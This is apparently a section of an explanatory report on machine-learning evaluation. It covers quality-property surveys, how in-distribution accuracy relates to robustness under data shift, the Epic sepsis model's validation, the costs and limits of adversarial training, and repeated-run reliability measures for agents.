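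In August and September 2025, 22 practitioners completed a survey about the list. Before rating its properties, they named properties they tested, giving 128 answers. Accuracy and related measures were the most common, at about 19%, followed by latency (the time one request takes), bias and the quality of outputs, at about 6% each. Lewis and colleagues see this as evidence that most testing concentrates on accuracy. The figures support that only weakly, since about four in five answers named something else. The question was also worded "do you (or should you) usually test", so the answers mix what practitioners test with what they think they should test.

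The practitioners rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important of the 30 properties. Explainability was among the bottom five for importance and among the five hardest to test. Literature reviews tend to rank explainability much higher, but they usually measure how much researchers write about a property, and a difficult, unsolved problem can attract many papers even if few developers work on it. The survey covered people who build and evaluate software, not the patients or loan applicants who might want an explanation. With 22 invited participants, it also cannot establish how important explainability is to developers in general.

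### Whether the lists help

A long list of required tests can make a project harder to finish. Suppose a company requires a model to pass 30 tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, independently of the others. A sound model then has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of passing them all. A team can avoid this problem by using the list as a reminder, discussing all 30 properties but setting requirements only for the few that matter in its project. ISO/IEC present their quality model partly as such a checklist, for checking that requirements are complete. The team must still decide what to give up when two properties conflict.

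Listing a property also doesn't make it measurable. The ISO/IEC definition requires a system to be robust "under any circumstances", which no test can show. Lewis and colleagues ask only that a component keep its level of correctness under specified faults or conditions. A developer can test that, for example by requiring at least 90% accuracy on photographs from a named camera. ISO plans a new edition of a companion standard, 25058, with measures for the properties in 25059, but in mid-2026 the new edition was still a newly registered project. The Software Engineering Institute's free testing tool, MLTE, already has at least one example test for each of its 30 properties, though each team has to adapt the examples and choose its own thresholds.

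There is less evidence that quality models prevent failures. All 22 practitioners agreed that testing a wider set of properties finds problems that would otherwise appear only in production. However, the survey collected opinions and did not compare projects that used such a list with projects that did not. Lewis and colleagues plan a larger evaluation and a study of people using the list in MLTE.

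## Does a more accurate model hold up better on changed data?

On many photo datasets, models with higher test scores also do better on new, somewhat different photos, often so consistently that one score nearly determines the other. This supports putting accuracy first. But researchers have also found cases, several of them medical, in which the relation is weak or reversed.

### Measuring robustness to natural change

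Robustness to natural change is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs change without anyone trying to fool it, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution accuracy) with its accuracy on data that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution accuracy). The simplest measure is the drop between the two. A model that classifies 92% of ordinary road signs correctly and 80% of snowy ones has a drop of 12 percentage points. A small drop can be misleading, because a model that classifies 55% of signs correctly in any weather has no drop.

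The drop also depends on how heavy the snow is. In 2018, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that adds artificial damage, such as fog or lost contrast, to ImageNet photographs at several levels of severity. Researchers add up a model's extra errors over all levels and divide by the extra errors of AlexNet, an early neural network. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, give the formula for this relative corruption error, which amounts to

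relative corruption error = Σ(error at each level − error without damage) for the model ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

A value of 0.6 means that damage costs the model 60% as much accuracy as it costs AlexNet.

An average can hide low accuracy on one group of cases, so some researchers report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A model that relies on the background can classify most of these pictures correctly but get waterbirds on land wrong. The numbers below are invented.

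| Group | Pictures | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 441 (98%) | 414 (92%) |
| Land birds on land | 450 | 441 (98%) | 414 (92%) |
| Land birds on water | 50 | 35 (70%) | 43 (86%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 30 (60%) | 42 (84%) |
| All | 1,000 | 947 (94.7%) | 913 (91.3%) |

Model A has higher accuracy overall, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%, compared with 84% for model B. Estimating worst-group accuracy takes plenty of data, since with 50 pictures, model A's 60% has a standard error of about seven points. Someone also has to decide in advance which groups to check.

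A fourth measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy a model achieves on changed data beyond what its ordinary test score predicts. It makes sense only if test scores predict accuracy on changed data.

### A line through a thousand models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. In most of the plots, the points lay close to a straight line.

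The axes of these plots are stretched near 0% and 100%. On an ordinary axis, the step from 98% to 99% looks the same as the step from 50% to 51%, although it halves the errors. The researchers therefore converted each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 69.1% becomes 0.5, 84.1% becomes 1, 93.3% becomes 1.5 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then

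probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) = slope × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

Suppose the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.5. The line predicts that a model with 84.1% accuracy on the ordinary test will get 69.1% on the changed data, and that a model with 97.7% will get 93.3%. The drop shrinks from 15 points to about 4, even though both models are exactly on the line. If the weaker model instead gets 74% on the changed data, its effective robustness is about 5 points. The stronger model, still on the line, has an effective robustness of zero, but most users should choose it because it is right far more often on both kinds of data. Effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method improves robustness beyond what its effect on accuracy would predict.

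The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains, for some of the comparisons.

| Training data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
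| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

When Miller and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the length of training or the settings, models moved along the line but not off it. Training first on a different dataset sometimes moved them off it. For the wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line, perhaps because ImageNet's photographs show objects from more viewpoints than a fixed camera does.

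Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation for the line. Imagine two classes of data as two round clouds of points, which a classifier separates with a flat boundary. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from a cloud's center to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. Now let the change multiply the distance between the centers by α and the spread by γ, and also push the centers in some random direction. In data with thousands of features, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the push hardly matters. Its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For every such classifier, then,

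probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(in-distribution accuracy)

This argument assumes that the change is unrelated to what the models learned. It fails if an attacker who knows the models picks the direction of the change. It can also fail if the change alters the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this second case on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the photographs. R² was only 0.44 with plain random noise, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

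The most serious exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue in different ways. Models that correctly classified about 95% of images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from a new one. Trends were also weak or irregular for some types of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 and for one version of the wildlife data. Miller and colleagues concluded that research should not focus only on ordinary accuracy.

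A tight line is also compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that nearly identical copies of a model can behave differently on changed data. The lines cover models from very poor to excellent, so small departures from them barely affect R².

### When the more accurate model does worse

On Camelyon17, models that are more accurate on familiar data may do worse on changed data, not just no better. Teney and colleagues found this pattern for many models in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), where ID and OOD stand for "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". They took ten networks that differed in their random seed, retrained only the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data, and plotted each network separately. In nearly every plot, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on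 the new one.

The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers, penalizing the layers in each set for relying on the same features. These layers covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the downward trend obvious. In some plots, accuracy at the old and new hospitals rose together up to a point, beyond which higher accuracy at the old hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one.

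Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such trends because of the models they chose. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band with no downward trends. Some studies also keep only the models with top scores on the ordinary test, which makes a trade-off impossible to observe. The researchers experimented on five more data sets and found inverse relations in four, including Waterbirds and one in which models sort scientific abstracts from different periods into 172 categories.

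The likely cause is a feature that helps on the training data but misleads on the new data, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Relying more on such a feature raises a model's test score but worsens its results after the change. Teney and colleagues say they do not know how common this is. Other researchers have used knowledge about the Camelyon17 images to exceed both the best ordinary accuracy and the best new-hospital accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit of the task.

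Wrong labels in the training data can produce the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, colored handwritten digits so that the color partly predicted whether a digit was below five. They flipped a share of the labels and trained networks until they fitted every training example, including the mislabeled ones. They tested the networks on correctly labeled digits whose color was less informative. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the original kind of data also did better on the changed data, but they did worse on it when many were wrong.

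The researchers repeated this with over 400 models trained on satellite images, in which they tied the type of object to the region of the world. With 50% label noise, higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on the changed data among models that had fitted all the labels. The relation stayed positive among models that had not, for instance because training had stopped early. With clean labels, it was positive even though the misleading link to region remained. A noise rate of 50% is very high, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism more than a common situation.

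To memorize a wrong label, a model must use details irrelevant to the task. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features. If new equipment shifts each feature by 0.1 in the unfavorable direction, the model's score changes by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to reverse its answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple classifiers. In their simulations, adding more data, some of it mislabeled, raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on changed data, because the model had more wrong labels to memorize. A developer can reduce the risk by cleaning the labels or by stopping training before the model fits them all.

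### Subsets that reverse the relation

Even when more accurate models generally do better on changed data, this may not hold for every kind of case. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for exceptions. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which models got each out-of-distribution example right. A program then searched these examples for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ordinary test accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together in a straight line, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

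Trying every subset would take far too long, so the program gave each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights gradually, with a penalty for straying from the required subset size. The researchers used 60% of the models for this search, another 20% to choose the settings, and the last 20% to measure the final correlations. The table shows the largest subsets they tried with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

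| Task | Changed data: examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest reversed subset | Correlation there | Rank correlation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
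| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |

In two collections of pictures of everyday objects, the largest subsets that showed a reversal contained 800 of 2,656 pictures and 250 of 3,929. Smaller subsets often showed stronger reversals. For 30,000 of the chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99.

Choosing examples by their results can create this pattern by itself. Suppose model A gets nine of ten images right and model B gets seven, including the one that A missed. B must then have missed three images that A got right. If those three are removed, B gets all seven remaining images right and A gets six. The more accurate model now scores lower on a subset containing 70% of the images, although B beat it on only one of them.

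With thousands of models, Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether the same subset also reversed the order of models that the search had not used, and found that it usually did. For chest X-rays, the reversal held even when the search and the final check used different families of network, though the strength of the correlation changed. Random subsets of a reasonable size kept a clearly positive correlation, and subsets of the most difficult examples did not reverse it nearly as strongly. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of these results. The result for Hospital 5 is more doubtful, because its positive rank correlation suggests that a few unusual models produced the negative figure.

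The subset sizes are easier to misread. As the ten images illustrate, a reversed subset of 77% means that the other 23% of the X-rays were enough to make the overall relation positive, not that better models did worse on 77% of them. The researchers also describe no test on images outside the search, so a hospital cannot tell whether its next patient belongs to the affected group. X-rays of patients with a certain category of condition around the lungs made up 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full set, too small a difference to identify who is at risk. The researchers asked other AI models what the selected X-rays had in common, but the answers were not reliable.

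The reversal was also absent in vision-language models with no specific training for these tasks. Their accuracies on the ordinary and selected examples correlated at 0.62 to 1.00. This fits the idea that the problem comes from patterns learned from particular training data, but both sets of examples may have been equally new, or equally familiar, to those models. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the usual positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging over varied examples, which is more cautious than the "is often" in a preprint.

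### Whether a larger model helps

Larger models usually have higher test scores, so size itself might add robustness, or it might only accompany better accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues examined this with CNS-Bench, a set of 192,168 images made by an image generator. It covers 14 gradual changes, eight of style (such as cartoon or tattoo) and six of weather or dust, each at five levels of severity. Earlier generated benchmarks only compared images with and without a change such as snow, but a car company may want to know how much snow its system can handle.

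In a test of more than 40 image classifiers, the largest of the five DeiT3 networks held up better on changed images than the smallest, with a relative corruption error of 0.58 compared with 0.75. After accounting for ordinary accuracy, however, the partial correlation between network size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.358. The larger networks' higher ordinary accuracy could therefore explain their whole advantage, and extra parameters brought no further benefit. This result comes from one family of networks and one set of generated images, so it may not hold for other designs.

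The choice of measure could also change which model looked more robust. ConvNeXt-B, a different design, classified about 93% of the unchanged images correctly and 79% of the most heavily changed ones. The DeiT3 network of similar size went from 91% to 79%. DeiT3 did better on relative corruption error (0.61 against 0.69, where lower is better), but only because it started with lower accuracy. ConvNeXt-B was at least as accurate at every level of change, and it did better on a measure that corrected for accuracy on unchanged images.

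Rankings also sometimes changed with severity. An older design, ViT, did better than its rivals on slightly painterly images and worse on strongly painterly ones. A buyer who knows roughly how severe the changes will be should compare models at that level, because the model with the best average over all levels may not be the best at that one.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a simple formula that used the same fixed weights at each one.

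In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. This and other such tests found that the model was often poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in these tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the warning may come too late to help, and the link between antibiotic orders and sepsis varies with each hospital's prescribing habits.

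Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version combines many decision trees and trains on local data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At each site, they set each version's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

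| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, and at three of the four its AUC was at least as high as Epic's own tests had suggested (0.83 to 0.86). Results still varied by hospital. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could miss many patients or give staff far too many alerts. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours.

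The figures leave out some difficult patients, as the Thai laboratory comparison did. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

All four health systems had adjusted version 2 using data from their own past patients before using it, so the improvement doesn't show that one fixed model can now be used safely at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues could not say how well version 2 works without the adjustment, and they advise each hospital to test it on its own patients. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

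## What resistance to deliberately altered inputs costs

An attacker can make an accurate image classifier fail by changing photographs too slightly for people to notice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the example of a standard network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, whose accuracy fell from 94.78% on the ordinary test to 0% under attack. More accurate models usually hold up better under natural changes to their inputs, but a high test score offers no protection against an attacker. Training a network to resist attacks takes several times as much computation and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

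### Accuracy under the worst permitted change

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every change an attacker is allowed to make. For CIFAR-10, the usual rule lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors) by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from dark to bright. The attacker also knows everything about the model.

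Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run strong attack programs and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might still succeed. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, tests every entry with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack.

Such small changes can add up, like the small shifts in irrelevant features that mislead models trained on wrong labels. Suppose a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, gives every input a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others can shift the score by

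3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the model answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, the attacker can reverse its answer for any cat image that scored less than 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. A model that handles random camera noise well can therefore still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

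Salvatore and colleagues found a related weakness in deep networks, which are not linear. They studied all the images that a network confidently labels "cat", including many that look like noise to people. In the standard network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every other image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can make the network label it "cat". Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these sets had fewer dimensions, as this explanation predicts, although even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than real photographs.

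### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training reduces a model's average loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training reduces the loss that remains after the worst permitted change. If θ stands for the parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change, the aim is

min over θ of: average over (x, y) of: max over permitted δ of: loss(model with parameters θ on x + δ, y)

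A program approximates the inner maximum. It starts with a small random change to the image, then moves each number in the image a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has moved by more than 8/255 from its original value, the program brings it back to that limit. After about ten such steps, it updates the parameters using the attacked image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step therefore takes nine times as much computation. A popular variant, TRADES, adds the loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the outputs for the original and attacked images. Developers set the penalty's weight to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness.

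### A task in which nobody can have both

The loss of ordinary accuracy could come from poor training methods or from the task itself. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task in which no training method can avoid the loss. A classifier must distinguish two classes, +1 and −1, using one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted very slightly toward the correct class.

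Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and each leans toward the correct class by 0.03. Each one alone points to the correct class only about 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can make the weak features lean by 0.03 toward the wrong class, and their average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a change this small barely affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

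To do better than 95% on ordinary data, a classifier has to overrule the strong feature when the weak ones disagree with it. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, so a classifier with an error of 1% can follow it in at most a fifth of those. Under attack, the 95% of cases in which the strong feature is right look exactly the same, with the weak features pointing the other way. The classifier will therefore get at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all cases. It could win some of the remaining cases only by making more ordinary errors than the gain is worth. If p is how often the strong feature is right, the general bound is

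robust accuracy ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × ordinary error

A model with an ordinary error of 4% can reach a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and one with an error of 5% can reach at most 95%. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the structure of the data.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they trained on few handwritten digits, perhaps because the attacked images served as extra examples. With the full training sets, it reduced ordinary accuracy.

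### Whether real images are like that

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that real image classes are much further apart. They compared each CIFAR-10 training image with every training image of a different class. Even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the permitted change of about 0.031. For photographs of house numbers, after they set aside three faulty examples, the smallest distance was three times the permitted change.

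If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class containing the nearest image will label every image correctly, even after any change smaller than r. This proof does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because its classes overlap. The classifier in the proof also needs access to every possible image of each class, but real classifiers learn from a limited sample. In addition, Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between images in existing collections.

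Their experiments suggest that much of the loss in accuracy occurs on new images. Under a ten-step attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. The researchers then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On the house numbers, this raised one TRADES network's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network still did better on unaltered images, with 96.7%.

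A theorem in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) also suggests that the conflict can be small for classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. If the attacker may move an input by ε, the best robust boundary stays within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. The result assumes that the data vary smoothly, which rules out Tsipras and colleagues' two-valued strong feature. With limited data, the number of examples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so the theorem offers little reassurance for images with 3,072 values.

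### What 186 robust models gave up

Researchers who present a robust model usually report its ordinary and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, grouped into four tracks by image collection and permitted change. Three tracks limit the change to each number in the image. The fourth limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5.

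Bunzel found a published score for an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture in 90 cases. The last column uses only these.

| Track | Robust models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average gap to ordinary models of the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each number by 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 (9) |
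| CIFAR-100, each number by 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, each number by 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 (30) |

The gap is smallest in the second track, where the attacker is most limited. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces a change with a length of about 1.7, more than three times that track's limit. The gap is largest for CIFAR-100, in which a model must distinguish 100 kinds of object.

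Averages over all models include some old and weak ones, so Bunzel also examined the most robust models in each track.

| Track | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Ten most robust: average gap to the median ordinary model | Ten most robust: average gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each number by 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −5.05 points | −5.85 points |
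| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −4.90 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, each number by 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −15.13 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, each number by 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −4.56 | −13.06 |

These gaps reflect both the effect of adversarial training and differences between architectures. They still matter to a buyer, who can choose any ordinary model, not just one with the same architecture as the robust model.

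The matched gaps are also inexact, because Bunzel took the ordinary scores from earlier publications and did not train pairs of networks in the same way. About a quarter of the robust models in the first CIFAR-10 track and in CIFAR-100 had extra training data, which may hide part of the accuracy loss. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, but the ordinary score came from an older training recipe. The accuracy loss has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% on ordinary images, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024, the newest in the ranking.

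### How far more computation helps

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, number of attack steps and amount of data. Among the best models at each level of computation, robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation raises a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%, while carbon emissions rise about ninefold. Training one large network took more than 16 days on four graphics processors.

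The best of the 320 models reached only 60.14%. When the researchers followed a published recipe that had reportedly reached 63.58%, they got 59.92%. They concluded that such results may depend on small training details. Using images made by an image generator increased the benefit of extra computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues relied much more on such images. They fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

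loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains, and both B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. Using the formula to choose N and D, the researchers trained a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder. Its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the same training computation. Their largest network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. Inefficient choices therefore accounted for some of the computation used in earlier work.

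The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the largest network needed. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, but the result suggests that developers are unlikely to solve the problem just by spending more on the same methods.

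### When the altered image no longer fits its label

The predicted limit of 90% led Bartoldson and colleagues to check the attacked images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 images that had fooled their best network. The researchers accepted the original label if at least two of the four chose it, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In some, the object had become unrecognizable. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

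If people would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on all the attacked images would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, and its participants knew its purpose, but it suggests that a model with perfect robust accuracy on this test would have to give some answers that people think are wrong. It also weakens the argument from the distance between classes, because an attacker can change a photograph of a horse within the permitted limits so that people take it for a deer, even though existing photographs of horses and deer may be far apart.

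### The bill for large models

Adversarial training is less practical for models that already take a lot of computation to train. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns to match images with text and can classify objects without special training for each task. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, note that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation, so earlier teams only retrained a finished CLIP model briefly on ImageNet. One such model's accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 74.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, it fell from 70.8% to 19.8%, so testing only on ImageNet would have missed most of the loss.

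Wang and colleagues used adversarial training from the start, on images from the web. They began with small images and two attack steps to save computation, then moved to larger images and up to four steps. The last and largest version took about a week to train on a cluster of Google's AI chips. It scored 74.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 60.0% under adversarial changes of up to 4/255, compared with 76.6% and 0% for the best OpenAI model they tested. However, their model was larger than OpenAI's and had different training data. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) reports 79.1% for an ordinary model of the same size as theirs, so adversarial training may have reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by closer to four points than two.

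*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and found that more data did little to improve robustness without quality control.

As language models grow, defending them may take less computation relative to their original training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computation a defense needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew with model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for its defense, but at least ten times as much for its original training.

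That target assumes an attacker of fixed strength. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that many attacks succeed more often when the attacker uses more computation, and Canale's summary of earlier work notes that attacks gained more from extra computation than adversarial training did. A defender who keeps the attack success rate below 10% today may therefore have to spend more computation on defense when attackers get more computing power.

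## How consistently language models and agents succeed

A language model can answer a question correctly once and then get the same, identically worded question wrong. It normally picks each token partly at random, favoring the more likely ones. Even when developers switch this randomness off, tiny numerical differences between runs can change the output. An agent works through many steps, so a small difference early on can lead to a completely different result.

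### What one run hides

Suppose agents A and B each complete 60 of 100 tasks. Agent A completes the same 60 every time, so its owner can give the other 40 to people. Agent B has a 60% chance of completing any given task, so somebody has to check all its work. Testers usually run each task only once, so they can't tell the two agents apart.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that used the model Sonnet to attempt each of 87 tasks five times. It succeeded at least once on 24 tasks but every time on only 12. A single run would have recorded about 17 successes, but not which ones the agent could repeat. When several models repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions, scores changed between runs on 18% of the tasks for GPT-Sol, the most consistent model, and on 46% for Sonnet, the least consistent.

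### Scoring repeated runs

Researchers summarize repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a system attempts a task n times and gets c attempts right, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets five of six runs right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Every choice of four includes a correct run, so pass@4 is 100%. For a single attempt, both measures equal ordinary accuracy, 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

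| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

Pass@k is useful when a person or program can recognize a correct answer among several, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. For an agent that issues refunds, the first attempt takes effect, so pass^k is more informative. A high pass@k also shows that a model can find a solution, even if it doesn't find it every time, and developers may try to make it more consistent with further training. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the model will do after that training.

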